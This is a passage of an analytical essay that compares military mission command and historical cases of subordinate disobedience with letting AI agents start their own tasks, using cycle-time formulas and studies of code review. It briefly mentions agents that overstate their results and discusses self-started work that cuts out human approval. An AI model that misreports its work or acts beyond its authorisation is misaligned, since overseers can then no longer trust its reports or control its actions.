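A value above 1 means a side did better than expected from its strength. Dupuy found that 100 German soldiers were as effective as roughly 120 of their opponents, and that Germans inflicted casualties at a rate about 50% higher than they suffered them.

John Sloan Brown, an American officer and historian, objected in the 1980s that the sample was unfair because too many of the German units were armored or otherwise select divisions, while the American ones were more ordinary. Another weakness of the method is that the score is whatever the model fails to explain. If Dupuy gave too little credit for fighting from prepared positions, for example, the defending Germans would look more skillful than they were.

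Even a perfectly accurate score would be weak evidence for the value of delegation, because training, experience, leadership and loyalty within units would all raise it too. Dupuy mostly credited the General Staff as an institution. Sigg's finding that junior German leaders in the same war seldom acted independently makes it even harder to attribute the difference to initiative. If delegation did account for all of it, an advantage of about 20% would matter a great deal in a long war, but it would be far smaller than the multiples people often promise for faster organizations.

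### McChrystal's raids

One example comes from Iraq, where General Stanley McChrystal commanded the special operations task force hunting the insurgent group al-Qaeda in Iraq. By his account, the force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, nearly 17 times as many, with little increase in staff or money.

*Command in a Complex Environment*, a leadership text from Singapore's defense ministry, presents the reorganization behind these figures as modern mission command. McChrystal started daily briefings where the parts of the task force shared operations and intelligence, and placed liaisons between units. He wanted the teams closest to a problem to decide what to do about it. He has written that he rarely added much when subordinates woke him to approve a strike. He had expected delegating these decisions to make them faster but somewhat worse, and concluded that they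 got better.

We can't tell from the raid count how much of the increase came from delegation. More surveillance aircraft became available, and analysts got faster at finding the next address from a captured phone, so each raid produced leads for more raids. The insurgency was also growing, so there were more targets, and no similar task force kept the old approval rules for comparison. If removing approvals explained the whole increase, teams would previously have spent about 94% of each cycle waiting for them (1 − 18/300), which is hard to believe.

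The number of raids also measures activity rather than results, and violence in Iraq got worse between those two Augusts. The count doesn't help us tell whether violence would have been worse still without the raids. The daily briefing is perhaps the most useful detail. McChrystal used it to give everyone more information from the center while he delegated decisions, so the case is evidence for doing both together.

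### When central direction works better

Some operations succeed only if their parts happen together. Lythgoe argues that a commander who wants to concentrate force at one point, or have units protect each other, needs central control at least for a while. Without it, the units may drift too far apart to help one another, even if each subordinate responds correctly to what he sees locally.

Supporters of mission command usually answer that a shared understanding of the commander's intent keeps everyone aligned, but Lythgoe argues that this understanding decays. The intent rests on a forecast of how the fight will develop, and that forecast is no more reliable than the plan that initiative is supposed to correct. As events diverge from the forecast, people faithfully applying the same intent begin to apply it to different situations, and they then need an updated account of the situation from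 their commander.

His best evidence is the Israeli army, which adopted German tactical ideas in the 1950s and delegated even more than the Germans had. In the Suez war of 1956, its brigades fought almost independently, with little more than a mission and an intent. Some did well and others didn't, and the brigades failed to support each other and often fired on their own side. Israeli commanders concluded that brigades had too much independence. By 1967, division commanders were coordinating the brigades and a higher level was coordinating the divisions, with spectacular results.

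The two wars also differed in other ways, however. In 1967 the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the first morning, which would have made almost any command system look good. A comparison within the Israeli army that year is more informative. Israel Tal's division improvised its way along the Sinai coast after its intelligence proved faulty, and the battle barely resembled the plan. Ariel Sharon's division made a tightly controlled attack on the fortified position at Umm-Qatef. Both succeeded, using different amounts of control for different tasks. At Kursk in 1943, initiative did the Germans little good because their problem was a prepared Soviet defense, not slow decisions.

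Lythgoe proposes that commanders alternate between control and delegation. They would impose the minimum control needed to bring units together, explain their intent, let subordinates act, and then use the subordinates' reports to coordinate again. Reading those reports also takes time, which any estimate of the time delegation saves has to include.

### The same calculation for an AI agent

The time an AI agent needs to complete one cycle of work has three parts. Let $h$ be the human starting time, from the moment a task could usefully begin until a person sets the agent to work. Let $a$ be the agent's own working time, and $r$ the time a person takes to review the result. If the agent may start by itself, $h$ disappears, and the cycle gets faster by a factor of

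$$G = \frac{h + a + r}{a + r} = 1 + \frac{h}{a + r}.$$

The second form shows what matters. The gain depends on how long people take to start a task compared with everything that happens afterward. With a human starting time of 30 minutes, it varies widely:

| Agent's working time | Human review | Cycle with a human start | Cycle without | Gain | Share of self-started tasks that must be worth doing to break even |
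|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | None | 510 minutes | 480 minutes | 1.06 | 94% |
| 10 minutes | None | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 | 25% |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 | 50% |
| Close to zero | 20 minutes | 50 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.5 | 40% |

Starting half an hour earlier hardly helps an agent that works all day on one job. As agents get faster, waiting for a person to start each job takes up more of the cycle, and the pressure to remove that wait rises. But if each job still needs 20 minutes of review, removing a half-hour wait can speed up the cycle by a factor of at most 2.5, however fast the agent becomes.

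The last column accounts for bad choices. People usually want the tasks they order done, but an agent choosing its own tasks will sometimes do work nobody needs. If only a share $p$ of its self-started tasks are worth doing, useful work speeds up by a factor of $p \times G$. In the fourfold case, an agent that is right a quarter of the time completes as much useful work as one that waits for orders (0.25 × 4 = 1), but does three useless tasks for each useful one. The slow agent in the top row must choose well 94% of the time to break even. This calculation favors self-starting agents by assuming that useless tasks only waste time. But it also assumes that people never order useless work. If only 80% of human-ordered tasks are worth doing, the fourfold agent breaks even at 20%.

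When a company runs many agents at once, the time for a single cycle matters less than how many tasks one person can keep going. Suppose a person has to work for the full 30 minutes of starting and 20 minutes of review. That person can handle 1.2 tasks an hour. If the agents start themselves, the same person can review three an hour, again 2.5 times as many. Adding more agents doesn't raise this figure but lengthens the queue for review, and waiting times grow as steeply as they do for an officer's subordinates.

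Much of $h$ may be time that passes before anyone thinks of the task. The design studio's owner could write "chase that invoice" in seconds, but three weeks went by because nobody thought of it. An agent that proposes tasks removes this kind of delay while leaving the decision to a person. If 25 of the 30 minutes pass before anyone notices the task and approving it takes the other five, proposals cut the 40-minute cycle to 15 minutes. That makes the cycle about 2.7 times as fast, compared with 4 times for an agent that starts tasks without asking. A human-only rule that allows proposals therefore gives up less speed than the simple formula suggests, provided that the human answers promptly. Full self-starting is worth the most when the owner won't answer, such as at three in the morning.

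### Where human time limits AI work

These numbers are invented. Programmers are a useful group for estimating how large $h$, $a$ and $r$ are in practice, because they have used AI agents longer and more heavily than most people and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely.

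Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone on an assigned task, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of software releases by only 30%. The gap between code written and software released was even wider for agents that work alongside the developer, which raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) by 65%, and releases by 20%. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

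Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort that the next stage requires. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means not easily. If the two inputs have equal weight, their kind of model gives the output of a stage as

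$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the material arriving from the stage before and $L$ is human effort. Start with both at 1, so that output is also 1. An unlimited supply of $X$ with no extra human effort then raises output only to 1.26. An agent that starts its own coding tasks adds to $X$, of which there is already plenty.

The study is observational, and people who adopt AI tools may be about to get busier anyway, although there was no sign of this in the weeks before adoption. It also leaves out software that companies write for internal use. People assigned the work, so the study did not test what happens when agents assign it to themselves. It does suggest that human time after the coding is a serious limit, so $r$ is rarely near zero for software that reaches the public.

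*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper compares developers with themselves before and after they adopted AI, and with colleagues in the same months, and attributes an increase of about 1.5 times to adoption and continued use. It could not determine how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

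The number of pull requests at the firm grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. According to He and colleagues, human reviewers did not speed up, and the firm coped mostly by handing review to automated tools.

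The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there was no sudden drop in quality. That measure would not capture slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The firm was close to an ideal customer for these tools, with unlimited AI budgets and much recent code, so other firms may see smaller gains.

Public projects show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific accounts may explain it. Among developers who operate fleets of agents, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before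 such tools were in use, and later fell below 30%.

So $r$ is partly a choice, and it affects how much speed a company gains by removing the human start. If the ten-minute task has 30 minutes of starting time and 20 minutes of review, removing the human start doubles the speed, from 60 minutes to 30. If the company has already dropped review, removing the human start quadruples the speed, from 40 minutes to 10. Each human step that a company removes makes the remaining ones a larger share of the total time, so a firm that has automated its reviews has a stronger reason to let agents start tasks as well.

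AI companies should be the furthest along in delegating work to AI. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", with some parts of the work becoming automated and humans still involved. According to Decrypt's article on the report, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes a similar division of labor across the industry, where people still choose the research goals and validate the results.

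The 88% is a share of changes, so it doesn't show how much time people spent on them. It includes changes where a developer steered the agent with one sentence and changes where the developer rewrote half the code. It does suggest that people spend time partway through tasks, which the formula would have to add to $a$. An agent that starts work at midnight and needs guidance at half past twelve has gained little. On a pessimistic reading, only the other 12% of changes could run without a person. If those went four times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the average 40-minute cycle would fall to 36.4 minutes, a gain of 10%. More optimistically, agents could start many of the 88% too and have useful drafts waiting when a person arrives.

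Google DeepMind's own chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview that appeared on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article explains this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. Such help can speed up $a$ considerably while people still start the work, so his claim contradicts the October report less directly than it may seem to. Outsiders will find the matter hard to settle. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

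Less is known about $p$, the share of self-started tasks worth doing. Oh and colleagues found a weak correlation between an agent's skill and its timing, which suggests that $p$ won't rise automatically as models improve. Research is a demanding test because choosing what to try is most of the job. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. This was a single comparison, and people had set the overall goal. It is also weak evidence about routine work, such as handling unpaid invoices, where a good choice is much easier to recognize.

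The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", points to the other side of the formula, the time people spend checking an agent's work. A reviewer can skim the work of an agent that reports its failures accurately, but has to repeat part of the work of one that overstates its results. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the lab's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Agents that choose their own research questions would add to that wave, and every result that someone has to check from scratch would increase $r$.

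## How delegated initiative goes wrong

An agent that starts a useless task wastes time, but an officer who starts the wrong battle can lose an army. If a well-chosen task gains an amount $b$, a badly chosen one costs $c$, and subordinates choose well a share $p$ of the time, letting them choose pays only when $pb > (1-p)c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, a subordinate needs to be right more than half the time for his initiative to help on balance, and if it does nine times as much harm, he needs to be right more than 90% of the time. The harm depends heavily on how the mistake happens, because some errors stay local and others draw in an army or a government. Subordinates also fail by waiting, as Bonin did at Königgrätz, but failures in which somebody acted are more instructive for a rule about starting tasks.

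### A local attack that commits everyone: Spicheren, 1870

In early August 1870, Moltke wanted the Prussian First and Second Armies to gather behind the Saar, a river near the French border, while the Third Army crossed the Vosges mountains farther south. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the Germans planned to cross the Saar on a wide front on August 9, then pin the French down and turn their flanks. General Karl von Steinmetz's First Army had orders not to cross and to coordinate with the Second Army, which had the use of the roads through Saarbrücken.

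On the evening of August 5, Steinmetz sent his whole force to the river anyway, according to Battlefield Anomalies' *The Battle of Spicheren*. The next morning his leading division, under Arnold von Kameke, found the bridges at Saarbrücken intact and the French gone from the hills just beyond. Kameke crossed to occupy the hills. The French had moved back only about a mile, to a stronger position on the Spicheren plateau, so his division ran into an entire corps.

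German commanders who heard firing marched toward it, and troops from both armies arrived a few at a time through the afternoon. Some belonged to Alvensleben, whom the General Staff had praised for marching toward the firing at Königgrätz. The French commander withdrew in the evening, with his flank threatened and no help from his neighbors. Sonnenberger reports that the Prussians lost two men for every French casualty, after losing one for every four Austrians at Königgrätz.

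Kameke's decision was understandable for a division commander who thought the enemy was leaving. But nearby units were in the habit of marching toward gunfire, and when they all came to his aid, he had effectively decided when and where two armies would fight. Their help rescued him but made the consequences of his mistake worse. First Army's troops blocked Second Army's roads and separated its main body from its advance guard. Moltke lost his chance to encircle the French near the border, though they might not have stayed long enough for him to do it.

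Moltke then switched to direct orders about roads, but he left the Third Army, which was operating separately, most of its freedom, and he restored the other armies' freedom after August 17. Steinmetz tried to protect his independence by hiding the location of his headquarters. On August 18 he launched a premature frontal attack near Gravelotte that Sonnenberger calls an "unnecessary slaughter", and in September the army moved him to a governorship in Posen. The General Staff's published case study of the border battles left out Moltke's criticism of them.

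### Acting on part of the picture: Kluck, 1914

In August 1914, Germany planned for three armies on its right wing to swing through Belgium and northern France and drive the French toward the Swiss border. Alexander von Kluck commanded the First Army, on the outer edge. Moltke's nephew, also named Helmuth von Moltke, directed the war from Luxembourg, too far back to follow events. He received no reports from the First or Second Army on September 1 or 2. On the evening of September 2, he ordered the Second Army to lead an envelopment of the French between Verdun and Paris, with the First Army following to protect its flank.

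Kluck had already turned southeast, passing east of Paris, to strike the flank of the French Fifth Army. His troops were ahead of the Second Army, and falling in behind it would have meant halting mid-pursuit, so he kept going. He informed Moltke on September 4 and demanded that headquarters keep him informed about the other armies. By then he had blocked the Second Army's advance and exposed the whole German right wing to an attack from Paris, where the French were assembling a new army.

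That army struck the corps guarding Kluck's flank on September 5. Kluck swung his forces around to meet it, which opened a gap between him and the Second Army that British and French troops advanced into. On September 9 the Germans began to retreat. The campaign was probably already in trouble. By late August the First Army was exhausted and 140 kilometers from its supply railway, and Germany's plan to pass west of Paris was no longer realistic.

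Kluck had good reasons for his maneuver. Sonnenberger mentions that it had succeeded in a 1905 planning exercise led by Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the original German plan, and that Kluck's chief of staff had taken part. To Kluck, the enemy looked beaten and its flank exposed. But he needed to know about the French buildup and the other German armies' plans, and neither he nor Moltke had all of this information. The Third Army's commander added to the problem by giving his men a day's rest on September 5, even after learning that this was widening the gap to his neighbor to 30 kilometers.

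Falkenhayn replaced Moltke, their common superior, on September 14, but Kluck kept command of the First Army until he was wounded the following spring.

### When disobedience succeeds: François, 1914

In August 1914, Hermann von François commanded a corps in the German Eighth Army, which had to defend East Prussia against two Russian armies. The plan was to let the Russians advance on either side of a chain of lakes and defeat them one at a time. François had argued for fighting at the border, and on August 17 he attacked at Stallupönen, against his orders and without telling his superior, Maximilian von Prittwitz. Army headquarters found out when his artillery asked for more ammunition. Prittwitz ordered him to stop, and François replied that he would stop once he had beaten the Russians. He took about 3,000 prisoners before pulling back, and Sonnenberger writes that "no consequences followed".

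Ten days later François was in trouble for attacking too late. Prittwitz had lost his nerve and announced a retreat behind the Vistula. Hindenburg and Ludendorff, who replaced him, wanted François to break into the flank of the Russian Second Army near Tannenberg. He delayed because much of his artillery and ammunition had not arrived, and Ludendorff had to urge him twice. He attacked in force on August 27 and broke through. The next day Ludendorff ordered him to turn north, but François continued east, across the Russians' line of retreat. The Germans captured around 90,000 men.

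Both acts of disobedience turned out well, but they differ under the drill regulations of 1906, which allowed an officer to depart from an order that events had overtaken. François could justify his delay at Tannenberg because his guns were still on trains, and his superiors knew what he was doing. His advance to the east is harder to excuse on those grounds, though he could see the Russian retreat better than Ludendorff could. At Stallupönen, nothing had changed since the army made its plan. François disobeyed because he disagreed with the plan, and he hid the battle from the person who could have stopped it. If the Russians had trapped his corps there, the Eighth Army might not have been strong enough to win at Tannenberg.

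Judging by results can encourage gambles that lose on average. Suppose an unauthorized attack succeeds seven times in ten, and a failure loses five times as much as a success gains. By the formula, the attack is worthwhile only if its success rate is above 83%, so at 70% the average result is a loss (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8). But a superior who looks only at results will praise the seven in ten officers who win.

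François's career went much the same way. In the autumn he sent supreme headquarters a telegram complaining about his new army commander, and the Kaiser was so impressed that he gave François the army. In November Hindenburg and Ludendorff asked him for his best corps. He sent a weaker one instead, and they had him removed.

### Testing the edge of a permission: the Mitla Pass, 1956

On October 29, 1956, Israel dropped a paratroop battalion near the Mitla Pass in the Sinai, and the rest of Ariel Sharon's brigade drove across the desert to join it. The landing served a political purpose, because Britain and France had secretly agreed with Israel to treat fighting near the Suez Canal as an excuse to intervene. Israel did not need the pass itself, and headquarters refused Sharon's requests to take it. Sharon, who apparently didn't know about the agreement, worried that his men were exposed on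 open ground. On October 31 a visiting staff officer allowed him to send a patrol into the pass, provided it avoided a serious fight.

Sharon sent two companies in half-tracks, with tanks and mortars, under a battalion commander. Egyptian soldiers in caves and along the ridges let the column drive in and then opened fire. Freeing the trapped men took the rest of the day and hours of close fighting after dark. The battle killed 38 Israelis and wounded about 120. The brigade then left the pass, which it no longer needed.

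The permission was clear enough, since a patrol is normally a small party that goes to look and comes back. Sharon called his force a patrol but sent one that could fight a battle. A limit that depends on a label is easy to stretch, because the subordinate who wants to go further also decides what to call his action. The condition that he avoid a serious fight was no better, since whether one broke out depended partly on the Egyptians.

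Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, was angry that Sharon had misled headquarters. But in his published diary of the campaign, Dayan wrote that he considered it worse for a unit to fail to carry out its task than to do more than he had asked. An inquiry did not lead to a court-martial. Sharon's career stalled for several years, although by 1967 he was commanding a division.

### Officers with a policy of their own: Mukden, 1931

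While Kluck and Sharon were trying to win wars their governments were already fighting, Japanese officers in Manchuria started one that their government did not want. In 1905, Japan had acquired a lease on the southern tip of Manchuria, a region of northeastern China, along with a railway running north from it. The Kwantung Army, which had about 10,400 men in 1931, guarded both.

Otterstedt (2000), in *The Kwantung Army and the Nomonhan Incident*, blames the army's independence on an overly aggressive leadership doctrine. The doctrine, *dokudan senkō*, called for initiative in emergencies, especially when time was short and communications were poor, but it did not authorize officers to make policy. Another term, *gekokujō*, described juniors dominating their seniors. A 1906 ordinance also let the governor of the leased territory use force whenever he judged that there was an emergency. Both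 the doctrine and the ordinance gave wide discretion to anyone who could declare or cause an emergency.

The first attempt came in 1928. IMTFE's *Japanese Aggression Against China*, part of the Tokyo war crimes tribunal's judgment, describes how a colonel on the Kwantung Army's staff planned the murder of Zhang Zuolin, the Chinese warlord who ruled Manchuria, while Prime Minister Tanaka Giichi was still trying to work with Zhang. On June 4, Japanese soldiers blew up Zhang's train. The plotters also wanted to mobilize the whole Kwantung Army and exploit the confusion, but a staff officer who apparently didn't understand their purpose blocked the order.

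Tanaka obtained the emperor's permission to court-martial those responsible. His war minister agreed in his presence, but then suggested within the ministry that the General Staff be encouraged to oppose it. The minister then reported that a trial would force the army to reveal military secrets, and Tanaka gave up on it. In July 1929 his cabinet resigned, in part because its attempt to punish the killers had turned the army against it. The colonel, Kōmoto Daisaku, retired quietly.

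His successors planned more carefully. By 1931 two Kwantung Army staff officers, Itagaki Seishirō and Ishiwara Kanji, were preparing to seize Manchuria. Itagaki had told a friend in May 1930 that diplomacy could not settle Japan's disputes with China, according to IMTFE. Rumors of a plot reached Tokyo, and the army sent a general to restrain the officers. Sympathizers in the capital warned the two men, who moved up the date. When the general arrived in Mukden on September 18, Itagaki took him out for the evening. The general sympathized with the plot and did not insist on delivering his message.

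That night Japanese soldiers set off a small bomb beside the railway outside the city. It left a gap of about 31 inches in the rail, and a train crossed the spot safely soon afterward. The Japanese blamed Chinese troops, and some 500 Japanese soldiers attacked a nearby barracks. The roughly 10,000 Chinese soldiers inside had orders not to resist. Itagaki ordered the first attacks himself. The Kwantung Army's commander, Honjō Shigeru, was new to the post and had not organized the plot, but he approved the attacks that night and extended them along the railway.

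The cabinet declared it did not want the fighting to spread. On September 21 the commander of Japan's army in Korea sent troops into Manchuria without the emperor's authorization, and the next day the cabinet agreed to pay for them. The cabinet fell in December. The Kwantung Army overran Manchuria within five months, and in 1932 Japan set up a puppet state there. Itagaki later became war minister, and Ishiwara rose to direct operations on the General Staff.

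The doctrine of independent action cannot justify any of this, because the officers created the emergency themselves and the telegraph to Tokyo was working. Their soldiers had little reason to refuse, because Japanese military rules protected a subordinate who obeyed an illegal order. A few disobedient officers could therefore command thousands of men.

### How tolerated insubordination grew

The historian Danny Orbach's *Culture of Disobedience* (2015) has the fullest explanation of why so many Japanese officers thought they could get away with this. It examines more than ten incidents between 1860 and 1931 and attributes the problem to a series of government decisions that were each reasonable when made. Disobedience became more acute every time the government failed to deal with it.

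One example is the Japanese army's independence from the cabinet. In 1874 Saigō Tsugumichi led an expedition to Taiwan after the government had canceled it, arguing that a government order could not overrule the emperor's edict. Orbach explained on the Meiji at 150 Podcast (2019) that this helped convince Yamagata Aritomo, a founder of the modern Japanese army, to keep politicians away from soldiers. Yamagata made the chief of staff responsible directly to the emperor. The emperor of Germany, Japan's model, sometimes settled disputes between the army and the government, but Japan's emperor almost never did. Officers could therefore disobey their superiors and claim to be carrying out his will, and nobody could easily prove them wrong.

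Precedent mattered as well. Samurai rebels had helped overthrow the old regime in the 1860s, and later generations honored them because their motives were pure. An officer who broke the law out of loyalty to the emperor could expect sympathy. After naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in 1932, supporters sent about 350,000 petitions for leniency, according to the Meiji at 150 Podcast.

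In his later book based on this research, *Curse on This Country*, Orbach identifies three flaws in the Japanese system, according to Godart's (2019) review: the emperor's unclear will, an assumption that Japan should only ever expand, and the lack of any point at which expansion would be complete. An officer who seized territory was thus advancing an approved goal faster than the government wanted, which made it awkward to punish him or give the land back. Over time the offenders also became more junior. Senior figures planned the Taiwan expedition, middle-ranking officers seized Manchuria, and lieutenants led the rebellion in Tokyo in February 1936.

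Godart thinks Orbach moves too quickly from insubordination to the wars with China and the Western powers, where the military situation and Chinese decisions also mattered. He also asks whether Japan's navy, which operated in the same system, was less insubordinate, and if so, why. If it was, the system's flaws cannot fully explain the army's insubordination. Many Japanese politicians also wanted control of Manchuria and disagreed with the army mainly about how to get it, so weak punishment may partly have reflected agreement with the army's goal. Even so, the link between impunity and imitation is well supported. When Ishiwara visited the Kwantung Army in 1936 to stop its officers from meddling in Inner Mongolia, one of them told him that they were only following his example at Mukden.

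The Kwantung Army kept its independence until it lost badly. In April 1939 its staff wrote new rules for disputes on the border with Soviet-backed Mongolia, without consulting Tokyo. The rules gave local commanders very broad discretion. They could decide where an unclear border ran and were instructed, "Do not concern yourselves about the consequences". When fighting broke out near Nomonhan, the staff planned an air raid into Mongolia and informed Tokyo by the slowest available courier so that nobody could forbid it in time. The campaign ended with more than 17,000 Japanese casualties. Otterstedt writes that Tokyo replaced the army's leaders and withdrew the army's authority to commit forces only after this defeat. Two of the staff officers most responsible were back in central planning posts by 1941.

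### What a clearer statement of intent could have prevented

Supporters of mission command usually propose a clearer statement of intent as the remedy. It would have worked in only some of these cases.

| Failure | Would clearer intent have helped? | What else was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kameke attacks at Spicheren | Probably, if he had known that Moltke did not want a battle yet | A limit on how many units could join |
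| Steinmetz marches to the Saar | Unlikely; he had clear orders | Enforcement |
| Kluck turns east of Paris | Only slightly | Current information, in both directions |
| François fights at Stallupönen | No; he knew the plan and disagreed | A duty to report before acting |
| Sharon sends his "patrol" | Perhaps, if he had known why the pass didn't matter | A limit on the size of the force |
| Itagaki and Ishiwara seize Manchuria | No; they knew what the cabinet wanted | Punishment for the murder in 1928 |

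A statement of intent mainly helps subordinates who don't know what their superior wants. Kluck lacked information about the enemy and the neighboring armies, which Moltke could not have supplied in any statement because he lacked it too. In Sharon's case, the Israeli government could not explain its real purpose to every brigade commander without risking a diplomatic scandal. A superior who has to keep the purpose secret needs to set a firm boundary instead, such as a maximum number of men.

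A clearer statement of the government's intent would not have stopped the Mukden plotters, and might even have helped them by showing them exactly what to hide. Japan already had a rule much like human-only origination, since only the government and the emperor could decide to start a war. The rule failed because the plotters faced no consequences for breaking it and the results were popular.

### What armies did afterward

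None of these failures led an army to abolish initiative. Prussia responded to the trouble in 1870 by temporarily restricting the armies that had to share roads. Nelsen writes that Prussian captains and lieutenants often failed, sometimes disastrously, when the wars of 1866 and 1870 forced them to decide alone. But the army concluded that they lacked practice, and in 1888 it gave them more freedom and trained them to use it. By 1906 its official historian was more cautious. He used the fighting around Gravelotte to warn subordinates never to lose sight of the common purpose, and in Sonnenberger's reading he no longer treated initiative as good in itself.

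Individuals were rarely punished, and punishment had little to do with how serious the offense was. Steinmetz lost his command only after a second costly attack. François lost his when he denied troops to two superiors more powerful than he was. Prittwitz and the younger Moltke, who had failed to control their subordinates, lost their posts before either of the men who had disobeyed them.

Some of this leniency followed from German doctrine, which attached no disgrace to a sensible risk that failed, because an officer who feared punishment for an honest mistake would stop taking risks. But an army that forgives honest mistakes has to distinguish them from concealment and private aims by looking at what the officer knew and whether he reported it. Neither Germany in François's case nor Japan in the case of the men who killed Zhang did that. Japan finally punished its rebels severely after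 February 1936, when their disobedience threatened the army's own leaders. Junior officers had led about 1,400 soldiers into central Tokyo that month and murdered several statesmen.

Israel had put division commanders over its brigades by 1967, but it kept its preference for aggressive officers, including Sharon.

### The danger of famous cases

These cases show how large $c$ can get, but not how often subordinates choose badly, because the cases people remember are the ones with spectacular results. Historians rarely wrote about a captain who wrongly attacked a farmhouse and lost six men, or one who rightly moved a machine gun without asking. Reporting on AI agents is selective in the same way, because an agent that quietly does an unnecessary task does not make the news.

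Writers also choose cases that suit their arguments. Stahel warns in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* that varying interpretations lead authors into "a world of choose-your-own-adventure". For example, the General Staff used Spicheren to teach initiative, while critics use it to show its dangers. Both can cite Kameke's decision because it helped win the battle but also helped spoil the plan.

The cases also mostly involve senior officers. Kluck commanded an army and François a corps, and the plotters at Mukden could mobilize thousands of men. Captains and sergeants made most delegated decisions, which were far smaller, and their mistakes rarely spread beyond a company. A fair estimate of $p$ would require examining all the decisions in a sample of units and counting every departure from orders, including those that made no difference. Sigg's study of three German divisions comes closer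 to this than any collection of battles.

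## What made armies loosen or tighten control

Some armies loosened control when they faced dangerous opponents, but others tightened it, even in wars they were losing. Competition gives armies a reason to delegate, because an army that decides slowly can lose to one that decides faster. Five conditions help explain why only some did. Armies were more likely to delegate if they had lost a war or feared losing one, if their forces were too scattered for one person to watch, if messages often failed to get through, if subordinates were trained to decide well, and if rulers trusted their officers not to turn on them. Prussia after Jena met all five to some degree, and still took about 80 years to reach the drill regulations of 1888.

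### A fleet that waited for signals

For most of the century after its victory at Trafalgar in 1805, the British Royal Navy had no serious rival. Nelson's captains in that battle had known his ideas well enough to act on them without instructions. In *The Rules of the Game* (1996), the naval historian Andrew Gordon describes how their successors came to depend on a thick signal book and precise formation maneuvers, which an admiral could easily inspect and reward in peacetime.

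Vice-Admiral George Tryon tried to reverse this in the early 1890s by training captains to follow the flagship's movements with few signals or none. In June 1893, during an exercise, he signaled two columns of battleships to turn toward each other without enough room. The admiral leading the other column hesitated, then obeyed when Tryon asked by signal what he was waiting for. The collision sank the flagship and killed Tryon and more than 350 of its crew. The navy dropped his methods, although the accident happened because an officer followed an explicit order he had good reason to doubt.

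At Jutland on May 31, 1916, Admiral John Jellicoe's fleet fought the Germans under some 70 pages of battle orders. David Beatty, who led the battlecruisers ahead of the main fleet, turned toward the enemy at about half past two and signaled the turn with flags. Hugh Evan-Thomas was about five miles away with four of the navy's most powerful battleships. His flagship's crew could not read the flags, and he held his old course for several minutes. The battleships had joined Beatty about a week earlier, but Beatty had not met Evan-Thomas to explain how he meant to fight. The battleships began the battle well behind, and one British battlecruiser blew up before they could engage the German battlecruisers.

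That night several British ships saw German battleships crossing behind the British fleet. Their captains did not attack, and they did not tell Jellicoe, in some cases because they assumed he already knew. By morning the Germans had escaped. Britain lost 14 ships and about 6,100 men, while Germany lost 11 ships and about 2,550 men.

Jellicoe had a good argument for tight control. Britain depended on the sea for food, so losing the fleet could have lost the war, whereas sinking the German fleet would not have won it quickly. Captains acting on their own therefore had to be right almost every time. But this argument doesn't excuse the officers' silence during the night, because a commander who wants to decide everything needs more reports from his officers. Those who had learned to wait for signals had also stopped volunteering information.

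The Royal Navy rewrote its fighting instructions between the wars and practiced fighting at night. In December 1939, Commodore Henry Harwood told the captains of three cruisers how he meant to fight a stronger German ship, and that they should keep to an effective range without further orders. They met the *Admiral Graf Spee* off South America the next day and drove it into port. The change had taken about 20 years, in a navy whose officers had seen the old system fail.

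### Supervision by radio and helicopter

American commanders in Vietnam had better communications than those of almost any earlier army. In *Command in War* (1985), the military historian Martin van Creveld describes how a captain in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, with the brigade and division commanders circling higher up. Most fights were small and few happened at the same time, so several senior officers could give one captain their attention. Battalion commanders usually held their posts for only about six months, which gave them little time to learn which captains they could trust and a strong reason to show results quickly.

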